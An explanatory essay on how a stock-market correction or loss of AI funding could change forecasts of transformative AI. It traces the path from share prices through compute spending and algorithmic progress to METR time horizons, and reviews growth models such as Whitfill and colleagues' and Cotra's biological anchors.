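# Would a financial correction delay transformative AI? Capital, compute and AI timelines

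## How money becomes AI capability, and what a correction could change

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. A financial correction is a fall of 10% or more in share prices from a recent peak, though people who write about AI often use the word, or "crash", for any large loss of funding. Computing power, or compute, connects the two. AI systems have become more capable as companies have used more compute to build them, and spending has also grown. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the infrastructure spending of five technology companies at up to $828 billion for 2026. Many forecasts of advanced AI assume that such spending keeps rising. If it stopped rising, the forecast dates would presumably move, and the question is by how much.

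### What a timeline measures

A timeline is a probability distribution over possible arrival dates. The *Direct Approach interactive model*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calculates a probability for each year from the user's assumptions about investment, hardware prices, algorithms and the compute that transformative AI would need. People usually quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks transformative AI is as likely as not to have arrived. The median doesn't show how a crash could affect some years more than others. A crash might barely change the chance of arrival next year, because most of the chips for next year already exist, but considerably reduce the chance of arrival five years from now.

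The date also depends on the milestone. Transformative AI means AI with an effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Other forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person can. Some concern an automated coder, which would take over the programming in AI research, or superintelligence, which would outperform the best humans at nearly everything. These milestones may be years apart, and the same shock can delay them by different amounts.

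*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower compute growth would delay different AI milestones. It uses a measure from the AI evaluator METR called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Using a slowdown in compute growth taken from OpenAI's own spending projections, the paper projects when AI would manage tasks that take a person a month. The slowdown moves that date from 2029 to 2033 at a 50% success rate, and delays it by seven years at an 80% success rate. The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone is harder, so more of the progress towards it happens at the slower rate.

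### From share prices to working chips

Share prices matter to a company that needs to raise money. If the price halves, the company has to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount, and lenders usually charge more interest when a borrower's prospects look worse. The hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, could at first ignore most of this because they paid for AI out of cash, but they now also raise money from investors. Veiga (2026), in *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*, reported in June that Alphabet was raising $80 billion by selling shares and that Amazon had sold $54 billion of bonds in March.

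Income from other businesses still cushions the hyperscalers. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, told a reader of his essay on a possible AI crash that hyperscaler revenues do not swing much with the business cycle, so the companies' shares could crash without investment falling much. But he thought this less plausible than when he wrote the essay, because debt now funds more of the building, and capex (capital expenditure, spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) has grown relative to revenue.

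OpenAI and Anthropic have no search or retail business to fall back on. *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that they therefore depend on investors and lenders staying confident. However, in August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Readers of *Finance and AI Timelines*, a forum essay, suggested that Microsoft might rescue OpenAI, that Amazon might rescue Anthropic, or that a government might step in for fear of losing a race with a rival. These rescues are possible, but a crash in AI shares would hit Microsoft and Amazon at the same time.

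Managers decide whether available capital becomes capex, and they can go against the market. Kitson (2026) reported in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* that technology shares fell sharply at the end of October 2026, while Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon each signalled that they would keep spending heavily on data centres and chips. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has the formal power to continue even if other shareholders object.

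AI share prices do not always move together. On 14 September 2026, Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, fell more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, attributed the split to investors separating companies that need endless AI capital spending from companies that could profit by cutting it. Hyperscaler shares can therefore rise when investors expect less compute.

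Disappointing revenue is more likely to break this link. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, warn that companies may sharply reduce their investment if it fails to bring in revenue, and that capability gains would then depend more on better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect investors to decide in stages. They don't want to waste money on a thousandfold expansion, so they fund a smaller one, wait for products and look at the returns before deciding on the next.

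Turning money into working chips then takes time. Epoch AI estimates almost no delay for renting chips, about half a year for buying them in bulk, one to two years for a data centre and four to five for a new cutting-edge chip factory. These delays hold companies back in a boom, but they also soften the effect of a crash because earlier orders keep arriving. Todd guesses that a cut in capex made today might not have much effect for a couple of years, by which time further advances might have drawn in new money.

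### From chips to capability

A company divides its chips between research compute, used to train models and run experiments, and inference compute, used to run finished models for customers. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* puts Anthropic's 2025 bill at $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference.

*Finance and AI Timelines* argues that a correction would change this division. In a bear market (a long fall in share prices), investors would want profits, so AI companies would move people and chips from the race to AGI to products such as customer-service bots. One reader objected that the companies already chase all the revenue they can, and that the main way left to improve profits would be to slash research spending. This objection strengthens the paper's argument, because research is the part of the budget that a company can cut without losing this year's customers.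 Research compute could therefore fall even while total compute held steady.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-supplied developers together used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used only 10% to 15%. A developer that still had money after a correction could therefore keep expanding by outbidding other users, even if the total supply of compute stopped growing. A crash might also help such a developer, since Transformer suggests that survivors could buy compute at a small fraction of its cost.

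Most research compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes only about 10% of it to the final training runs of released models. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were roughly 23% and 12%. A company short of funds could protect its next big training run for a while by cutting experiments, and outsiders might not notice for a year. The harm would come later, because the company would have tested fewer ideas.

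Those ideas matter because compute alone does not settle how capable a model becomes. Better methods and better data let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. The usual name for this is algorithmic progress, and researchers combine it with compute in one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Suppose a company trains this year's model with 4 times the compute of last year's, using methods that are 3 times more efficient. Effective compute has risen 12-fold (4 × 3), so the new model should be about as capable as one built with last year's methods and 12 times last year's compute. If a crash then froze the compute budget while methods kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would only triple each year. A 144-fold increase, which would have taken two years at the old pace, would take about four and a half years.

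How much a compute freeze would slow AI progress depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and then stopped growing, twofold algorithmic progress would preserve a third of the former growth in effective compute, measured in doublings, and tenfold progress would preserve more than 60%.

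Even that may be generous, since it assumes that algorithmic progress continues by itself. Earlier work had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested key innovations from those years on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Much of the rest seems to appear only at larger scale. In one comparison, a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small compute budget and 26 times as efficient when the budget was thirty times larger. If the pattern holds for the biggest models, part of the progress credited to algorithms depends on growing compute and would fade when compute stopped growing.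 However, the experiments were tiny compared with a commercial training run, so this is a long extrapolation.

AI progress could become less dependent on money if AI systems improved AI algorithms fast enough for progress to speed up without more hardware. Forethought, a research organisation, considers this software-only acceleration in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The main objection is that research needs compute-heavy experiments, but Forethought ultimately does not find it convincing. If software-only acceleration is possible, a crash could postpone its start but might change little once it was under way.

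### A crash as a cause and as evidence

A crash takes money away from AI, which is its causal effect. It can also be a sign that AI was already doing worse than people believed, which is its evidential effect. Todd's essay *AI stocks could crash* includes both: a crash could lengthen timelines by reducing investment capital, and, depending on what set it off, it might reveal that the market expects less from AI in the near term. A forecast of when AGI will arrive, conditional on a crash, combines the two effects, as does Todd's guess that a 50% fall in AI shares could lengthen his timeline for transformative AI by a couple of years.

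If a government replaced every lost dollar the day after a crash, the crash would have no causal effect on AI timelines. A forecaster should still push the dates back if the crash came because new models had stopped improving.

The trigger therefore matters more than the size of the fall. A rise in interest rates can make AI shares fall, but that fall would be no evidence about AI itself. Todd notes that a sell-off could start merely because revenue failed to double in a year, even while the technology kept advancing. That would be evidence of slow adoption, but only weak evidence of slow progress. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the Nasdaq share index entered a correction in November 2026 after midterm voters backed limits on data centres. Such a vote is almost no evidence of what AI can do, but it might still slow AI, because limits on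 data centres directly restrict construction whatever share prices do next.

Share prices are a noisy signal of AI progress. Nvidia's shares fell 60% in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the current boom. Anyone who took that fall as news about AI would have moved their timeline in the wrong direction. To be consistent, a forecaster who lengthens a timeline when AI shares fall should also have shortened it when they rose. And if the forecaster has already seen the bad revenue figures that caused a fall, the fall itself adds little information.

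### Lower prices, flat spending and lower spending

People use "AI crash" to mean three different events. Prices can fall while spending holds up, as in late October 2026. Spending can stop growing, or it can fall. In the first case, the supply of compute grows as before unless more expensive capital later forces a cut in spending.

Flat spending would slow the growth of the stock of AI chips, even though companies would still be buying as many dollars' worth of chips as in the record year before. Epoch AI reports that hyperscaler capex has been growing about 70% a year and that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. To estimate the slowdown, we can start with a stock of chips that has grown steadily at those rates and set its present size to 100, ignoring delivery delays and assuming that no chips wear out.

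| Spending from now on | Stock after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Doubling time in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 70% a year | 221 | 488 | 1,079 | 10 to 11 months |
| Stays flat | 171 | 264 | 384 | 22 months |
| Halves, then stays flat | 136 | 182 | 242 | 29 months |

The stock keeps growing in every row, even after spending halves. But by the third year, flat spending leaves it 695 units below the old trend, and halving the budget lowers it by only another 142, so most of the shortfall comes from spending no longer growing.

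This matters if capability growth depends on compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues argue. In their model, halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If research compute followed the flat-spending row, the doubling time would lengthen to about fifteen months by the third year, even if no company cut its budget. The model excludes software-only acceleration. A developer could also avoid the slowdown for a time by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

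A one-off cut in compute spending would cause less delay than a lasting slowdown in its growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows OpenAI's compute spending roughly tripling each year, so if a crash cut it to a third and growth then resumed at the old pace, the company would stay one year behind. A comment on the forum LessWrong, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, describes a setback of similar size: a burst bubble might leave the compute behind 2031's models up to 3 times lower than an optimistic projection of a 200- to 400-fold increase. A lasting slowdown would widen the gap every year. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the same forum, estimates that if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, funding can no longer sustain the current pace, and repeating this decade's increase in training compute would take until around 2050.

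## A growth model that ties capability to compute

The rule that growth in the time horizon slows in proportion to research compute comes from a model that Whitfill and colleagues published in November 2025. Anyone can use the rule to convert a guess about how a correction would affect research compute into a delay with simple arithmetic. The rule follows from two equations and several assumptions, some of which look weaker now than they did in 2025.

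METR's time horizon measures how hard a task an AI agent can manage, based on how long the task takes skilled people. METR gives the agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks against the clock. METR then fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%. The 80% time horizon is shorter because the agent has to be more reliable. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

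### Two equations for progress

The first equation connects the time horizon to effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is the compute used to train the model, and A is the efficiency of its algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is the function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. At this stage Whitfill and colleagues assume only that F is smooth.

The second equation describes where better algorithms come from:

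dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which algorithms improve, and E is experimental compute, the part of research compute that a company spends on trying out ideas. The equation adapts a standard economic model of how research produces ideas, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones's main input was researchers, while Whitfill and colleagues use only experiments, on the view that compute holds back AI research more than labour does. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra experiments speed up research, and β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A makes the effect of β easier to see:

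growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

As algorithms improve, A^β grows, and the same number of experiments yields a smaller percentage gain. A company that wants steady algorithmic progress therefore has to keep increasing its experimental compute.

Suppose experimental compute grows at a constant rate. If algorithms improve too slowly to match it, the top of the fraction outgrows the bottom and progress speeds up. If they improve too fast, progress slows down. It settles at the rate where top and bottom grow equally fast:

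growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues use an earlier estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With that value, algorithmic efficiency would grow 3.7-fold a year if experimental compute quadrupled each year, and 1.9-fold if it doubled.

They estimate that, with compute growing as fast as it has, progress gets halfway to its new rate within months. The simple proportional rule is therefore a reasonable shortcut for a slowdown, but a poor one for a complete freeze. If E stopped growing, the rule would put algorithmic progress at zero immediately, whereas in the original equation it fades gradually. For example, if β = 1 and methods had been improving 3.5-fold a year, they would still be improving at a rate of 1.7-fold a year one year into the freeze, and 1.3-fold after three years. If this equation is right, the rule is too pessimistic about the first few years, and the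 earlier example of a frozen compute budget, in which methods kept tripling in efficiency every year, is too optimistic.

### From the equations to the proportional rule

The derivation uses an elasticity, ε (epsilon), which is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Since effective compute is A multiplied by C, its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates (strictly, of their logarithmic growth rates). So:

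growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

The idea equation gives the growth of A, which can go straight into this formula:

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

If a company always divides its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow as fast as the total, R:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R

The ratio λ/β is fixed, but ε could still change as models get bigger, and then halving compute growth would not reliably halve horizon growth. Whitfill and colleagues use two "stylised facts", the economists' term for broad regularities that ignore small deviations, to rule this out.

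The first fact is that the time horizon has grown at a constant rate. When it announced Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged task set, METR (2026) described the seven-month doubling in its original data as a smooth trend. The second is that total research compute has also grown at a constant rate. No company publishes such a series, so Whitfill and colleagues built one for OpenAI from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They then converted dollars into arithmetic operations, with some guesswork about which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them. The result is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale from 2018 to 2025.

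If Y and R both grow at constant rates and λ/β is fixed, ε must also be constant. A function with constant elasticity is a power law, so the time horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to the power ε.

The paper's estimate of ε is 0.454, so doubling effective compute would lengthen the time horizon by 37%, and doubling the time horizon would take 4.6 times as much effective compute. About half of that increase would come from better algorithms, which themselves depend on compute. Multiplying 0.454 by (1 + 0.95) gives 0.89, so the time horizon should grow slightly more slowly than research compute, and five doublings should take about 50 times as much research compute. This is close to OpenAI's history, in which the time horizon and research compute grew at nearly the same rate.

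That agreement does not establish that compute caused the progress; the causal claim comes from the model's equations. Any two quantities that grow exponentially have growth rates in a fixed ratio, even if neither affects the other, and OpenAI's staff and revenue were also growing in those years. Most importantly, growth in OpenAI's research compute never slowed for long between 2018 and 2025, so the data contain no example of a lasting slowdown, which is the case the model is supposed to predict.

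### The test on Llama and Qwen

One part of the model can be checked directly. If algorithms stay fixed and only training compute changes, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. The slope should be the same for every family of models, because better algorithms raise the line without changing its slope.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose models come in several sizes but share nearly the same training methods. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the Qwen time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They then fitted a single slope to the resulting 30 data points, letting each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The slope explained about 91% of the variation left after accounting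 for those starting levels (an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean that all the combinations had the same slope and every point fell exactly on its line).

The largest models fell somewhat below the line. One likely reason is that Meta trained its 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models on the same body of text. The biggest model had too little text for its size, so its extra compute improved it less than it could have. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula, which predicts a model's training loss (how badly it predicts text) from its size and the amount of training data. They calculated the least compute that could have reached the same loss and used that in place of the actual compute, which raised the R² to 0.949.

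They call the evidence broadly consistent with the theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two families and the line still bends a little at the top. The high R² does not settle whether the bend is real, because a straight line and a gentle curve can fit almost equally well over the four orders of magnitude tested and still separate widely beyond them. The test also covers only the first equation, so it provides no evidence on whether fewer experiments would slow algorithmic progress. Other theories could also predict the same straight line.

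Whitfill and colleagues also used ε to estimate how fast algorithms improve. They calculated how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the observed time horizons, subtracted the growth in training compute, and attributed the rest to algorithms. Their estimate is about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold is well inside that interval. But in this model, faster algorithmic progress would not protect against a compute slowdown, because that progress also comes from compute.

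### The projection from OpenAI's spending plans

To make a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues turn the proportional rule into a formula:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

They took the past ratio from OpenAI, the company with the most data on both quantities. For the future, they used OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

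The four-year delay to one-month tasks at a 50% success rate (2033 instead of 2029) and the seven-year delay at 80% both come from this path. One-week tasks at 50% are delayed by only two years.

A milestone that AI would have reached before 2028 arrives on time, and harder ones slip more because more of the journey to them remains when growth slows. If growth falls to a fraction f of its old rate:

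delay = time remaining at the old pace × (1/f − 1)

Halving the growth rate delays a milestone by one month for every month that remained at the old pace. Cutting growth to a quarter delays it by three months for each of those months. Requiring a higher success rate has the same effect as choosing a more distant milestone. If an AI's 80% time horizon is always a fifth of its 50% time horizon, reaching one-month tasks at 80% takes 2.3 more doublings than reaching them at 50%. Those extra doublings take 16 months at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, and 33 months at half that pace.

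The 2033 date rests on spending plans that OpenAI drew up during a boom, not on a forecast of a crash. Those plans still show compute growth slowing after 2028. Whitfill and colleagues also cite Epoch AI's work on longer construction times as a reason to expect slower growth. They call their scenario mainly illustrative and offer a web app where users can enter their own compute path. With this scenario as the baseline, a correction adds delay only if it makes the slowdown earlier or deeper.

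### Five doublings at the old pace and the current one

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the longest time horizon METR had measured by mid-January 2026 at about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Five doublings would raise that to 160 hours, about one working month.

At seven months each, five doublings of the time horizon take 35 months. If compute growth halves at once and the time horizon responds immediately, each doubling takes 14 months and the total is 70 months, a delay of 35. If compute growth halves only after two years, the first 24 months of progress happen on schedule and the remaining 11 months' worth takes 22, so the total is 46 months, a delay of 11. The second case is probably closer to what a correction would do, because chips already on order would keep arriving after a crash.

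But the doubling time is now shorter than seven months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary summary of METR's data, gives 129 days, or a little over four months, as of October 2026 for the trend since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. The table compares the two speeds for five doublings and for ten. Starting from five hours, ten doublings would mean projects of about two and a half working years.

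| Doublings needed | Time per doubling | Compute growth continues | Growth halves at once | Growth halves after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 months | 35 months | 70 months | 46 months |
| 5 | 129 days | 21 months | 42 months | 21 months |
| 10 | 7 months | 70 months | 140 months | 116 months |
| 10 | 129 days | 42 months | 85 months | 61 months |

At the current pace, a slowdown that starts in two years comes too late to affect the one-month milestone. Even at the slow end of the interval, 158 days per doubling, the slowdown would delay it by only about two months. The more distant milestone is still delayed by a year and a half.

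AI has also passed the five-hour starting point. Cotra reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Reaching a 167-hour working month from there takes 3.8 doublings. At 129 days per doubling, AI would get there around June 2027, before the slowdown in Whitfill and colleagues' scenario begins and well before 2029, the date their paper gives on the old trend. If the current pace holds, their four-year delay to one-month tasks at 50% reliability disappears, although harder milestones would still be delayed.

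The June 2027 date is rough. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which alone could move the date to anywhere from August 2026 to November 2027. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task set. When METR announced that set, only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

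The doubling time itself is better established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short, which is about 1.2 doublings, or five months at the current pace.

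### What the faster pace means for the model

The speed-up is hard to explain with a theory that starts from constant growth. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the time horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If the doubling time falls from seven months to 129 days, the time horizon grows about 65% faster. Under the proportional rule, growth in research compute should also have sped up by 65%, but the OpenAI series looks close to a straight line through 2025, so something other than total research compute probably contributed.

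Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, is one possible cause of the acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay that puts recent growth at tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of compute spending. Companies could increase the compute for reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute while its share was small, but once the share is large, it can grow only about as fast as the total. If so, the acceleration was a one-time gain, and the seven-month rows of the table will become the better guide again.

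The task set may also explain some of the change. METR found that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and the newer task set has more long tasks.

If the extra speed has a lasting source that does not depend on compute growth, a compute slowdown would delay progress less than the table shows. Suppose compute growth accounts for the old seven-month pace and something else accounts for the speedup since then. Halving compute growth would then halve only the part of progress that compute explains. The doubling time would rise from 129 days to about six months, and five doublings would take 30 months instead of 42. Forecasting the delay therefore requires knowing why progress sped up as well as its current pace.

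### Staff, AI researchers and the division of compute

In the main model, experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, although companies also need people to design the experiments and interpret the results. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers, L, to the idea equation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to experiments. They use an estimate of 0.67 for OpenAI, so labour counts for about twice as much as experimental compute, and they assume OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. If compute growth halves while hiring continues as before, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff numbers have grown much more slowly than compute, so they account for little of the growth despite labour's large weight. Training compute also affects the time horizon directly,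 regardless of research labour.

In the seven-month example, a 45% fall means that five doublings take 64 months instead of 70. Even that six-month difference might disappear in a crash because, as the paper notes, the same investment pays for both chips and staff. If growth in hiring also halved, the time horizon would grow at half its original rate, and five doublings would again take 70 months.

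The appendix counts only human researchers, but AI systems that do research could increase the supply of labour much faster. Suppose effective research labour grew fivefold a year and compute had been growing fourfold. With the same formula and values, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by only about a third. This calculation still assumes that labour growth does not depend on AI progress. In reality, better AI would supply more research labour, which would then produce better AI.

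Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude that feedback. Experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress in their model, so AI labour cannot speed it up and software-only acceleration is impossible. They state that the model is accurate only while compute is the bottleneck, or until such an acceleration begins. Because the model assumes that AI progress depends on compute, the proportional rule is not evidence that this dependence will continue. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from AI labour has already ruled out the strongest bottleneck views, though he still finds later bottlenecks plausible.

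The assumption that compute is split between training and experiments in fixed proportions could also fail in a correction, if a company protects its next training run by cutting experiments. Suppose it has 100 units of research compute, uses 10 for training and 90 for experiments, and then its budget is frozen. It can still give its next model four times as much training compute, as it would have without the freeze, by raising training to 40 units and cutting experiments to 60. It cannot repeat this, because another fourfold increase would take 160 units, and it is now running a third fewer experiments. New models could therefore look better than the proportional rule predicts for a year or two. According to another appendix to the paper, which covers shifts of this kind, the error is small when training and experimental compute grow at similar rates, but here training compute would rise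 while experimental compute fell.

### Extending the power law

All the long-range dates depend on ε keeping its value from 2018–2025. To test what happens if it falls, Whitfill and colleagues replaced the straight line through the Llama and Qwen data with a curve, which allowed each further increase in compute to add less than the one before. The best-fitting curve did have declining returns, and it improved the fit slightly, raising R² from 0.949 to 0.972. But with the curve, the slowdown in OpenAI's spending delayed one-week tasks at 50% reliability by seven years instead of two.

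Declining returns lengthen the delay because they raise the compute each milestone needs, so more of the increase has to happen after the slowdown. A modest bend in 30 data points from only two model families makes a difference of five years. Both families date from 2024, before companies put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, so it may be that neither the bend nor the straight line describes how newer models improve.

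The same proportional increase in time horizon is harder for AI at some points on the scale than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

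The leading models crossed the easy range between roughly 2023 and early 2025, in the middle of the period Whitfill and colleagues used for their trend. Part of the growth in that period may have needed unusually little effective compute, in which case the past ratio would overstate how much capability additional compute will add later. But the relation is steady at longer task lengths, as a power law requires, and growth did not slow after the models left the easy range.

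Returns to compute could also rise. In a January note on the limits of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) says there is a good argument that time horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially, because AGI would have an infinite one. A person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, and the same may be true of a sufficiently capable AI. But METR adds that there is little data on how sharply growth would speed up. Its tasks are also self-contained, while most human work that lasts for months involves other people, so it is unclear what a very long time horizon would mean. The growth model's estimated delays are a lower bound if returns to compute decline and an upper bound if they rise.

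## Forecasting models that include spending

Whitfill and colleagues' model starts from a company's compute and leaves out the funding. Most of the other quantitative forecasts start with the money. They estimate how much effective compute transformative AI would need and project how much a developer could afford each year. The forecast date is the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required one. The affordable amount is a product:

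effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Spending means the cost of the largest training run, and operations per dollar is the amount of arithmetic that a dollar of computing buys. A forecaster can estimate the effect of a loss of funding by lowering the spending and recalculating the date. The new date depends heavily on the model's assumptions about the other two factors, and on whether spending recovers.

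### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra published the best-known model of this kind in 2020, when she worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Nobody knew how much compute transformative AI would take, so she used the human brain as a guide. Epoch AI describes the brain as a proof of concept, because the compute that "trained" it can evidently produce a general intelligence. There are several ways to count that compute, and Cotra used six, which she called biological anchors. One counts the computation in a human lifetime, and another counts all the computation over the course of evolution. She weighted the six to get a probability distribution for the compute that transformative AI would need with 2020 methods.

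Cotra fixed the path of spending in advance. The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040. The ceiling on spending is 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which grows by 3% a year. She based that ceiling on earlier megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's US GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.

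Cotra considered share prices when reasoning about what companies could afford. According to passages of her report reproduced by Hadshar, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019. Cotra thought that a large technology company could also borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project like this, or $100 billion to $500 billion. That sum would halve if share prices halved. But the model doesn't include share prices, so simulating a crash requires guessing a new spending path.

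With Cotra's inputs, there was about a 46% chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute later provided a rough test of how much this estimate depends on spending. In 2022 it ran a forecasting tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier contests. Some questions resembled Cotra's inputs, and Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

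| Input or result | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that the compute is affordable by 2050 | about 46% | about 20% |

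The superforecasters' inputs implied a median date of around 2090. Their most optimistic inputs gave a 32% chance by 2050 and their most pessimistic gave 7%. According to Hadshar, spending growth accounted for more of the gap than any other input. However, the drop from 46% to 20% also includes the effect of more expensive compute, partly offset by faster algorithmic progress, and there is no separate figure for spending growth.

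The superforecasters' spending path is also much lower than what most people imagine when they talk about a crash. On that path, the cost of the largest training run doubles every 8.4 years, which is growth of less than 9% a year, and would reach only about $300 million in 2050.

This forecast failed almost immediately. By the time forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI had probably already spent more on training GPT-4 than the superforecasters expected anyone to spend on a single run by the end of 2024. In 2024, OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on the final training runs of its released models, according to Denain and Wu's figures. One team of forecasters had argued that easy money might be ending, citing cost-cutting at Meta and Google. Another had noted that training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years. At least some of the forecasters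 had mistaken a slump in the technology industry for a lasting change in what companies would spend, and a forecaster who cuts the spending input after a sell-off could repeat that mistake.

Spending also explains only part of the superforecasters' scepticism. Their inputs gave about a 35% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2070, but when asked directly, they gave a median probability of 3.75% for transformative AI by that date. The direct question set a stricter condition, that the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. Still, most of them would probably have rejected Cotra's model whatever spending path it used.

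### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, released in May 2023, estimates the compute needed for transformative AI using scaling laws, the formulas that relate a language model's size and training data to how well it predicts text. It calculates how much compute a model would need to write so much like an expert that a human judge could tell them apart only after reading a very long passage. The default length is about that of a scientific paper. There may be ways to automate research that need less compute than imitating human scientists, so Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound and shifts its estimates downwards.

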